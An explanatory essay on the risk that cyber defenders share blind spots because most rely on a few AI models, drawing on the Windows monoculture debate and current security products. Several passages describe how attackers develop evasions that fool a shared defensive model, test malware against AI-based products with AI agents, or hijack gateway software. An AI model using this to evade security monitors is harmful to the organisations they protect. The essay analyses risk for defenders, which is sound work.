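# Correlated blind spots when most defenders rely on the same few AI models

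## What AI defenders do and how few models they depend on

In computer security, a correlated blind spot is a gap that many defenders share because they depend on the same tool. Such blind spots matter more now that organisations give much of their security work to AI models, and most of the strongest models come from a handful of American companies. Good models help all their users, but an attack that the models all miss may succeed against any of those users.

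*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that security products have used simpler kinds of AI for decades. The newer generative models can also read source code, follow an argument through a long incident report and write software. Here, a defensive model means any AI model that finds flaws in code, reviews code changes, detects and investigates attacks, or writes fixes.

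### The four jobs

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner doesn't want. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For example, a buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Finding the flaw means spotting the faulty lines, while exploiting it means working out exactly which input will cause a crash or give control of the machine. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, but exploiting them helps too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and keeps defenders from wasting time on a false alarm. The best-known example comes from Mythos Preview, a model that the AI developer Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. *Frenemies at the Frontier*, from the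 newsletter Resilient Cyber, recounts that the model found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD.

Defenders use the same skill to review changes before code goes live. The security company CrowdStrike sells a service that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus model to look for unknown flaws in a customer's applications, so that developers can fix them before release. Tenable, another security vendor, uses OpenAI's models to inspect third-party add-ons for AI agents before a customer installs them.

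Security software raises far more alerts than its operators can read, so someone has to decide which ones are worth investigating. Proofpoint, an email security company, has an agent that uses OpenAI's models and Proofpoint's own data to investigate an alert and recommend what to do next to a human, who makes the decision.

AI defenders also help fix weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and returns each finding with a category of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested patch, which a person must approve. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a similar effort for free software, called Patch the Planet. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 projects had signed up, including the programming languages Go and Python.

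The publicity around the newest models makes their improvement at finding flaws seem clearer than it is. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also given out a lot of free computing credit, so part of the increase may come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that other AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one stands out for wasting less of people's time. This is still a solid reason to use AI models to find flaws, but a weaker reason for everyone to use the same one.

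### What two defenders can share

Suppose a hospital buys a security service. Software on its machines collects records of logins, file changes and network connections. The vendor's product picks out the records that look odd, adds what the vendor knows about the hospital, and sends a request to a large general-purpose model, called the foundation model. The request may pass through gateway software, such as the popular LiteLLM, which holds the access keys, forwards requests to one model or another and returns the answers. The product turns the answer into an alert or a patch. The vendor also periodically sends new code or detection rules to its customers through an update channel.

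Two hospitals can share a foundation model, a product, a gateway or an update channel without sharing the others. Hospitals with the same product get the same updates, though the vendor could send their requests to different models. Hospitals with rival products may share only the model.

Competing security products already commonly run on the same model. Wiz has an automated attacker that probes customers' web applications the way an intruder would. Palo Alto Networks offers an expert-led service that looks for hidden flaws and maps how an attacker could chain them. CrowdStrike has the service described above, and TrendAI uses a model to research flaws and protect customers until a patch arrives. These companies compete for the same budgets, and all four offerings run on what Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) calls "the same underlying Opus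 capability".

The products still differ. Wiz gives the model its own map of the customer's cloud systems, and CrowdStrike wraps the model in its own agent software. A flaw that one product misses may well be caught by another that prompts the model better. Only measurement can show how much of what a product misses is due to the model and how much is due to everything around it.

A customer will have trouble finding out which AI model a security product uses. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that people who use a partner's product never deal with Mythos directly. The model runs in the background on a set task, and they receive only the result, such as a patch or an alert. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) similarly limits model access to the approved partner. There is a good reason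 for this, since someone who can't prompt the model can't steer it into writing an attack, but it also means that a hospital with two security suppliers may not know that both rely on the same model. Model names can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The supply in late 2026

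Anthropic and OpenAI now run security businesses that sell both directly to defenders and to the vendors defenders already use.

In February 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code Security, a scanner that reviews code and suggests patches, as Resilient Cyber notes. In April Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to companies that make the software and hardware nearly everyone else runs on, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June the project grew to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

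The Glasswing partners used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which is a different use from building a model into a security product for customers. Palo Alto Networks, for example, found about seven times its usual monthly number of flaws in its own products. This use matters for shared blind spots because if Mythos overlooks a flaw in a router's software and nobody else catches it, every buyer of that router gets the flaw, whichever defensive model the buyer runs.

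Claude Security came next, as a public beta for business customers at the end of April. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* lists CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz as the vendors then building the Opus 4.7 model into their tools. Since August, Claude Security's scans can also run on the stronger Mythos line, and Anthropic has been working with its partners to put Mythos in their products. The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations have to apply for direct access to it.

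OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, which has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work on OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive jobs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists sixteen security companies, with one use for each. They include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Sophos and TrendAI, so many of the industry's best-known competitors buy from the same supplier.

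Four of those five, all but Sophos, are also Anthropic partners. A second model makes up for the first one's misses only when both look at the same thing. If they do different jobs, the customer depends on both. CrowdStrike, for example, uses OpenAI's models to rank risks in customers' cloud systems, and it announced Opus 4.7 for finding and repairing flaws (CrowdStrike, 2026).

A commonly cited figure for concentration is 88%, usually described as the share of business spending on model APIs that goes to three providers. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, published on 9 December 2025. It is the sum of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.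 Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies that November, asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each operation and checked the result against public financial figures.

The figure is therefore a year-old estimate of American spending, and it doesn't directly measure defence. A company might spend heavily on AI for customer service and protect itself with a cheap scanner. A security vendor counts as one buyer even if it sends a model alerts from thousands of customers. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, a total of 77%, but those shares measured usage rather than spending, so the trend isn't very informative either.

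Other sources disagree about which company leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used customer data from the payments company Ramp and reported in March that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending among companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from an even split with OpenAI ten weeks earlier. The ranking varies by source and month, but the top companies stay mostly the same.

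Nobody seems to have published a count of how many organisations use each model somewhere in their defences. The partner lists are the best substitute, but they show only who has access, not how much work the models do. The share of organisations using them is probably rising, because AI labs expect to make money from cyber defence. *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, and that OpenAI's finance chief expects a "huge business" within two years. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI labs will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027. By comparison, Menlo estimates that companies spent $37 billion on all generative AI in 2025. The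 forecast may well be too high, but even a fraction of that revenue would put these models into far more places than they are now.

### Ways to fail together

A blind spot is a kind of input or flaw that a model reliably misses. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the security company Echo ran three leading models over the same code, only one of 121 potential flaws appeared in all three models' results. Some of the misses may be blind spots, while others are bad luck that a second run would fix.

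An evasion is an attack designed to keep a defensive model from recognising it. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products, collect new techniques from published research and report what got through. Whether an attacker can practise like this against the defender's own model depends partly on how the model is released. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private, while an API-only model, such as Mythos, runs only on its provider's servers.

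Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than independent failures would. If two products each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a hundred. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both will miss it one time in ten, and the second product adds nothing. Real pairs of products presumably fall somewhere in between, and the more their blind spots overlap, the less protection the second product adds.

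A monoculture is a population of defenders that all depend on the same model, product or component. The market of late 2026 contains many smaller monocultures, such as all the customers of one vendor, or all the products that send their requests to Opus. The market as a whole is not a monoculture, since it has at least two large suppliers of models and many products built on them.

A shared defender can fail everyone who relies on it by missing an attack. No alarm goes off, so the victims may learn of the gap only when somebody investigates a break-in.

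An intruder can also take over the defender. Security tools tend to have wide access to the systems they protect, so an intruder who controls the tool gets that access too, and the attack looks like a trusted product. Gateways are exposed because they hold keys to several models at once. Nanos and colleagues list a supply-chain attack on the LiteLLM gateway among the incidents of recent weeks.

An AI defender can also stop working without an attack, because the provider has an outage, a faulty update goes out, or a customer loses access. Everybody notices at once, which is an advantage over an attack that the defender silently misses. GAO suggests that organisations keep a fallback for critical security work, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for when an AI system fails or becomes unavailable.

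People who argue about monoculture often treat shared blind spots, shared security compromises and shared outages as one problem, but the remedies are different. A model from another developer may catch what the usual one misses, but it doesn't help if both models sit behind the same hijacked gateway. In an outage, a much worse tool will do for a while, as long as it doesn't depend on whatever broke.

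OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published in August 2026, asks companies and governments to give far more defenders capable AI, starting with essential services such as hospitals and water utilities. More than 150 organisations joined the call, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Few people object to better defences for hospitals, but they disagree about whether most of those defences should rely on the same few models. One question is whether the improvement in each defence outweighs the added chance that a single gap lets attackers through all of them. Another is whether defenders could share the best models and still vary them enough to prevent that.

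## The case that shared models turn one weakness into a weakness everywhere

The worry about shared AI defenders extends an old argument about Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that nearly every personal computer ran the same operating system and so had the same flaws, which meant that an attack that worked on one machine would probably work on others. It cited an estimate that Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

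### The warning about Windows

Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack could hurt a whole society. The first hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. There are few of these targets, so a government that knows where they are can spend heavily on protecting them. The second kind cascades, with each computer it takes over attacking others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread this way through Windows machines, and Geer and colleagues attributed the worms' speed to how predictable the next machine was.

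A backup computer doesn't stop a cascade if it has the same flaw as the first and the attack can reach both. Backups help against chance failures, such as a generator breaking down, because two generators rarely break on the same day. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted society to run several kinds of computer, much as a farmer plants several crops so that one blight can't destroy the whole harvest.

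They also thought Windows was unusually flawed, because Microsoft had tied its programs together so tightly that nobody could fully understand them or easily replace a part. They estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems. This estimate is weak, because they assumed that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code and didn't count any. Their concern about how widely Windows was used applies more easily to today's AI models than their concern about how badly they thought it was made.

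Their main remedy was to limit each operating system to no more than half the computers in any critical industry or government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible products, and to offer its Office programs on rival systems. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into separate operating system and applications companies, because they thought this would only create two monopolies.

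The reaction to the report was mostly about politics. The security company @stake, which had Microsoft as a client, fired Geer, its chief technology officer, the day after publication. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) quotes @stake's research director, who did not dispute the basic premise but found the report "a bit one-sided". The members of the trade association that published it included Microsoft's rivals Sun and Oracle, and a lobby group that Microsoft had helped found called it a "shameless" campaign. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that nine academics had declined to sign, all because it was "too hot for their position", though one of them, Avi Rubin, gave other reasons.

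A better test of the argument came in 2004, when Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. According to CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a blog post from a Princeton technology policy centre, Charney mostly attacked the proposed remedy of diversifying systems. He argued that if two systems split the market evenly, attackers would either learn to attack both or not bother, because Slammer had caused great disruption by infecting fewer than 0.2% of the machines on the network. Most of the audience sided with Geer both before and after the debate, though by a smaller margin after. *Monoculture Debate* agrees with both men, concluding that monoculture is dangerous but that its critics don't have a compelling cure.

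### The same argument for AI defenders

If an attacker writes a malicious script that a popular model judges harmless, any defender who passes the script to that model should get the same wrong answer. The argument starts from this claim, which is only roughly true. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a test in which eight models' verdicts on code changed from run to run, and trivial renaming flipped GPT-4's answer in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, but today's products also add their own prompts and data to a request, which could change the answer too. Still, the argument only needs a script that fools the model in one product to be likely to fool it in the others. Running the same evasions through several products built on one model would test this directly.

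Attackers need skill, time and many failed attempts to find an evasion, but they can reuse it by doing little more than copying it. An evasion that costs a million dollars to develop would be a poor investment against one regional hospital but might be worthwhile against a thousand. The more defenders share a gap, the more attackers gain from finding it, and the more effort they will put into looking.

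In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, formalize this argument as a theorem about financial firms whose AI agents all run on one foundation model. They assume that the attacker's gain from breaking the shared model rises in proportion to the number of agents, while the cost of breaking it stays the same. Above a certain number of agents, the shared model therefore becomes the attacker's best target. The result depends on both assumptions. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say that estimating the real ones remains an open problem.

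Sharing a model affects accidents and attacks differently. In one analysis, the probability of a faulty update doesn't depend on how many firms use the shared model, so sharing makes an accident more damaging but no more likely. Sharing makes an attack both more damaging and more likely, because attackers choose where to spend their effort and the shared model offers the greatest return. Adding AI monitors built on the same model doesn't solve the problem, since they have the same weakness.

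A model's average accuracy is also misleading when an attacker can choose the inputs. A detector that misses one malicious file in ten thousand is excellent if files arrive at random, but an attacker who knows which file gets through can send that one to everybody. Ghanem contrasts this with a recommendation system, whose mistakes users tend to ignore, whereas an attacker looks for a defender's mistakes and reuses them. There is good experimental evidence for part of this argument, since researchers have built working malware that a detection model classifies as harmless. How easily an outsider can do the same to a leading model available only through an API is a separate question.

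### One model family in every role

Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University and the University of Liverpool, worries about a single organisation that uses one family of models to write its software, defend it and probe it for flaws, rather than about many organisations sharing one model. Security depends on these stages having different blind spots, so that the reviewer or the tester may still catch what the developer overlooks.

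Ghanem's model of this goes back to research on redundant software in the 1980s. Let X be a programming task, b(X) the chance that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw, and t(X) the chance that the tester then misses it. If the builder and tester err independently on any given task, the chance that a flaw gets past both of them, averaged over all tasks, is:

P(escape) = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X))

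The first part is the product of the two average failure rates. The second part, the covariance, is positive when tasks that are harder for the builder also tend to be harder for the tester. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and neither fails on them. On the hard half, the builder introduces a flaw 20% of the time and the tester misses it 40% of the time. The average rates are 10% and 20%, so multiplying them would predict an undetected flaw in 2% of tasks. The true figure is 4%, because all the failures are in the same half.

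Some of this happens with any two parties, since some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem expects a shared model to make it worse, because the patterns a model tends to write are also ones it tends to treat as normal. The proposed test divides the actual escape rate by the rate expected under independence. The example above gives a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 for builders and testers from the same model family, across all kinds of flaw, would refute the claim.

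Nobody had run that test for all three roles when Ghanem wrote, and Ghanem calls the claim a hypothesis. Experiments on pairs of models, covered in a later section, give it some support. Ghanem also acknowledges that AI can do this work well. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws.

Ghanem thinks buying the tester from another company may not be enough, because companies train on much of the same public code. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that models trained by distillation may inherit their teacher's weaknesses. However, Mitchell reports that 100 of the 121 potential flaws in Echo's test turned up in only one model's results. This suggests that the models don't all have the same blind spots, though they could still share some.

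Ghanem puts more trust in tools that don't learn from examples. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, can't inherit what a language model has learned about normal code. But it will miss flaws that don't cause crashes, such as a rule that gives the wrong employee access to the payroll. No tool that checks code against a written specification can catch a mistake in the specification, so Ghanem wants people to keep control of specifications.

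### Attackers and defenders with the same training data

Van der Baan (2026), of the security consultancy NCC Group, extends the worry to attackers' tools in *The Symmetry Problem*. AI systems for attack and defence both learn from public records of security flaws, such as vulnerability databases, bug reports and conference talks. These records contain many flaws that are easy to describe and recur across many programs, but far fewer that depend on what a particular application is supposed to do.

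A customer might change the account number in a web address and see somebody else's invoice. The request is well formed and the server answers normally, so a scanner doesn't flag it. Recognising the flaw requires knowing who should be allowed to see the invoice. Van der Baan argues that attackers' and defenders' AI tools both tend to miss such flaws, and that a human attacker who understands the business can exploit them while those tools are used against each other elsewhere.

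The evidence here is thin. Van der Baan cites a comparison of AI attack tools, which succeeded about 87% of the time on known flaws and 13% under realistic conditions. The gap is large, but the two settings differ in more than whether the flaws were in the training data. Van der Baan also notes that all the flaws Google's Big Sleep system was confirmed to have found in 2024 were memory errors. That may partly reflect where Google pointed it, and those finds came long before Mythos.

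Even if van der Baan is right, the reuse argument doesn't apply well to these flaws. A mistake in one company's billing rules usually doesn't exist at another, so an attacker has to start again with each victim. The most worrying shared gap would be one that many defenders miss and a single technique can exploit everywhere.

### How far the comparison with crops and Windows holds

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) starts with the Irish potato famine, in which genetically identical potatoes all succumbed to the same rot, then explains why computers are different. The Storm worm reached only between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system had different firewalls and antivirus programs. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise,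 and two operating systems provide little of it compared with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America.

AI models differ from both potatoes and Windows in how failures spread. Blight passes from plant to plant, and Slammer passed from machine to machine. But when one hospital's AI model misses an attack, that doesn't infect the hospital next door. The attacker still has to deliver the attack to each victim, which takes time, though automation makes it easier. So the argument about reuse applies to AI models, but the 2003 argument about cascades doesn't directly apply.

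Central updates are another big difference. Nobody can replace a potato crop in the middle of the season. Windows could get patches, but when Slammer struck, many owners hadn't installed the six-month-old patch for the flaw it exploited. The provider of an API-only model can change it once for all customers, but first has to learn about the gap, and a missed attack sets off no alarm. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model still have to install the new version. A bad update also reaches everyone as quickly as a good one, which is the accident in Nagaraj and Lee's model.

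Variation between runs helps less than it might seem. Suppose an evasion gets past a model nine times in ten, with each attempt independent. An attacker who tries it on a thousand companies that use the model will get past it at about nine hundred of them. Still, the other hundred or so attempts raise alarms, and a vendor who sees them all could warn the other companies. The warning might come in time to stop an intruder who is still looking around, but it won't recover data the intruder has already copied.

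The crop analogy also leaves out intent. Unlike blight, a criminal or a government can study the most popular defence and aim at it. Geer's own version of the analogy was more accurate. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* reports that he argued in the 2004 debate, "It is the predators who force the prey to diversify."

Seven years after the Windows warning, the security research firm Securosis observed in *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) that much of its argument had assumed Microsoft had a culture of insecurity, and that the company had since begun to take security seriously. A widely shared product can become safer without losing market share, which is probably the best historical reason to doubt that breaking up a monoculture is the only way to deal with it.

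Part of the old argument for monoculture doesn't carry over to AI. In the magazine exchange *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith answered Geer that computers already varied in their defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls, even where they shared everything else. Schneier used the same variety to explain why Storm infected so few machines. If the defences start running on the same few models, some of that variety disappears.

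### Replies to the main objections

One objection is that attackers have easier targets. A leading AI company can pay for excellent security, and police, intelligence agencies and perhaps a foreign military will pursue anyone who attacks thousands of organisations at once. Nagaraj and Lee accept that this deters most criminals, who want money and can get it from less protected victims. They think it deters a government preparing for sabotage much less, and that such attackers will cause the worst losses. If so, a long record of contained, mostly criminal attacks is weak evidence about the danger. That is a fair point, but it makes their view hard to test, because years without a disaster hardly count against it.

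Another objection is that people share blind spots too, since programmers read the same textbooks and make similar mistakes. Ghanem agrees, but says a human reviewer only needs different blind spots from the model that wrote the code. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may still adopt it and miss the same mistakes, so Ghanem would have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's.

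In a comment under the CITP post, Geer replied to Charney's complaint that a second operating system would achieve little. He read Charney as conceding the danger and pointed to early research on artificial diversity, such as giving each machine its own randomised instruction set. An attacker would then face many variants instead of two, and nobody would have to build a rival to Windows.

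## The case for uniform, high-quality protection

Some supporters of artificial diversity also want everyone to run the same software. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the usual warnings about monoculture are oversimplified, and that a monoculture with automatically generated variation is a sensible defence. They thought attackers usually have easier options than exploiting a flaw common to every machine. If so, giving everyone one good defence may do more than giving them many mediocre ones.

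### Three kinds of attack

Birman and Schneider worked on this question for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. Their report on a 2007 workshop, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes.

Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine, such as leaving a default password unchanged. Uniformity helps prevent these attacks because a few experts can work out one secure setup and copy it everywhere. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly set one up badly.

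Technology attacks exploit mistakes in software. Uniformity makes these attacks worse, as Geer had warned, and diversity helps. Windows Vista already shuffled where the operating system's code and data sat in memory, so an attack written for one machine would probably crash another instead of taking control. Birman and Schneider wanted the same for applications. But this protection works only some of the time, and a crash is still a serious problem for an air force in combat. It also does nothing about features that work as intended but were bad ideas.

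In a trust attack, an intruder takes over one computer and uses its access to other machines on the same network to reach them. Diversity makes this easier, since a network with several kinds of machine offers several ways in. The remedy is to limit the access that machines have to each other.

Birman and Schneider dealt with configuration first because even a hostile government is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one works. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the obvious ones failed, so they advised the Air Force to standardise immediately and add artificial diversity soon after. Their argument is weakened by the workshop's lack of data on how common configuration attacks were, and they could only suggest that the National Security Agency probably knew.

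The argument for uniform protection still favors diversity against technology attacks, and an evasion that fools a shared AI model most resembles one of these. The argument therefore supports sharing AI defenders mainly while attackers still have easier ways to break in.

### How most break-ins start

Attackers still seem to have easier ways in. Exploited software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach study, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). These flaws started about 31% of breaches, according to a law firm's summary that describes them as known flaws (Mintz, *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly blames "years of technical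 debt" and missing basic protections (O'Flaherty, *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 2026).

A defensive model can have blind spots and still be very useful against this kind of attack. It needs to detect that a server runs old software or that an administrator left something open, and provide instructions for fixing it. There is also some evidence that a uniform set of basic protections works. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) reported that organisations using Cyber Essentials, a government-backed list of basic controls, were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to sign up, so the scheme itself probably accounts for only part of that difference.

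Critics can reply that the main bottleneck is installing fixes for known flaws rather than finding new ones. CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in vulnerability exploitation on slow patching more than on attackers' use of AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, while the time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43. A model that only finds more flaws could make the backlog worse. One that also writes, tests and installs fixes would help much more, but defenders would have to trust it to change live systems.

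The Verizon figures also end about six months before Mythos Preview appeared, so they provide little evidence about attackers with the newest tools. Official forecasts offer some support for both sides. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. That is a reason to get decent protection to everyone quickly. But in an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC also considers it highly likely that skilled attackers will use AI-enabled automation to help evade defences.

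### Organisations with little defence of their own

The argument for sharing the same few AI models is strongest for small organisations. Geekzone's *SME cyber security vulnerability jumps as attacks hit medium-sized businesses hardest* (2026) describes a New Zealand government survey in which 53% of small and medium-sized firms, and 76% of those with 20 to 49 employees, had faced a cyber threat or attack in the previous six months. Because these figures include threats, many of the firms may have lost nothing, but 44% of the medium-sized firms that were attacked called the effects moderate to severe.

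A dental practice with 30 employees isn't going to compare the blind spots of three AI models. If it doesn't buy a popular security product, it will probably rely on an old antivirus program and the updates the office manager remembers to install. Small firms' defences are already diverse in that each firm makes its own mistakes, but Geer wanted a different kind of diversity.

However, the best shared models may not reach smaller firms. *CYBERUK 2026*, a blog post about a speech by the UK's security minister, warns that a national strategy built around AI could exclude these firms while making the country more dependent on a few large providers. Large organisations would then share the same gaps, while small ones would still be unprotected.

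Each new customer makes a way to evade the shared model more valuable to attackers, but a firm that previously had almost no defence is probably still better off with the model. Most of the added risk falls on other customers, such as a hospital that could have afforded a different one.

### Repairing a gap for everyone

A popular system also gets more scrutiny, and its supplier can use what anyone learns to protect all its customers. For example, if an email security product lets a malicious attachment through to an accounting firm, the supplier can repair the flaw for every customer.

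1. Someone notices the miss. The firm's investigators trace the break-in to the attachment and tell the vendor, which searches its records for similar files sent to other customers.
2. The vendor adds a temporary filter, such as a rule that blocks the file and close copies of it, and sends the rule to everybody.
3. The model's developer retrains it on examples of the trick, along with harmless files that look similar, and checks that the new version hasn't become worse at anything else.
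4. The vendor deploys the new version and removes the filter if it no longer needs it.

The filter can go out within hours. Antivirus companies have long sent out new signatures (patterns that identify known malware). Schneier gives fast signatures and patches as one reason big internet worms don't infect everyone. If the accounting firm's neighbours all used different products, each vendor would have to discover the attack itself or hear about it from the others.

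Noticing a miss is probably the slowest step in fixing it. A quiet intruder may stay hidden for months, and the model's developer may never hear about a miss that a vendor's customer discovers. A filter is quick to add but narrow, so the attacker may get past it by rewriting the file. Retraining can also be slow, especially for a vendor that rents its model and has to wait for the developer. In the meantime, the vendor can change its prompt or add another check. Deployment is fast for an API-only model, though a careful vendor will try the new version on a few customers first in case it breaks something.

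Central repair is much slower when the model has overlooked a flaw in software, because retraining the model doesn't fix the software. The software's maker still has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC has warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft fixed a record 1,235 flaws in one November release. A hospital's IT department may struggle to install fixes as quickly as a central supplier can produce them.

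HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* reports that flaws in three widely used products led to 29 of the incidents that the NCSC handled. Critics of uniform protection can cite the damage done by just three flaws, but supporters can reply that three patches, installed in time, would have prevented all of it.

How well central repair works also depends on how the attacker uses the gap. If a criminal attacks a few companies a week, the vendor has time to respond and protect the rest. But if a government saves its evasion and uses it everywhere on the same day, a fast repair mainly prevents a repeat. Nagaraj and Lee worry most about this second kind of attacker.

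The extra scrutiny also has limits. Few outsiders can study the strongest defensive models, since access goes mainly to approved organisations. Even in widely inspected software, a flaw can go unnoticed for decades, as the OpenBSD bug did.

### The cost of variants

Each extra variant adds maintenance work. The analyst firm RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company adding a second operating system has to watch for flaws in both. eWeek's *There's More than One Monoculture* argued that deliberately making the mix more complex would probably lead to more human error. Schneier didn't think a second system would double the cost, since some expertise overlaps, but he thought one system locked down by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew them less well.

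A security team has to write and test prompts for each AI model it uses, learn which of the model's alarms to ignore, and check everything again when a new version arrives. A small team could easily end up with two badly tuned models instead of one well-tuned one.

Schneier also argued that a mixed network is less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest part. Whether this is right depends on how the parts are combined. Suppose two models each have an independent 10% chance of containing a gap that an attacker can use. If a company uses one to guard half its email and the other to guard the rest, the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is 19%, compared with 10% if a single model guarded everything. If both models check every message and either can block it, the attacker has to get past both, and the chance that both have a gap is 1%. The company is then much safer, though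 it will also get more false alarms.

The weakest-part argument applies less well to separate organisations, such as hospitals on different networks. If hospitals use different models of equal quality, the average number of hospitals with a gap stays the same, but they are much less likely to all have one at once. If the shared model is better than the alternatives, using it lowers that average, which has to be weighed against the greater risk of simultaneous gaps. The break-even point is calculated in a later section.

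Diversifying may also be impractical because there may not be enough good alternatives. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". There are similarly few leading AI models, but gateway software makes switching between them easier than switching operating systems.

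### What hiring algorithms can and can't teach security

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture in hiring, where every employer ranks job applicants with the same algorithm. Critics object that an applicant whom the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They find no general reason to expect sharing to exclude any particular group more often, though it may change who those ten people are.

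This reply doesn't apply to security, because the number of break-ins isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends heavily on the limit on jobs. They give film awards as a case without such a limit. If every jury used the same ranking, the same actor could win every prize. An attacker facing a shared defensive model is in much the same position as that actor.

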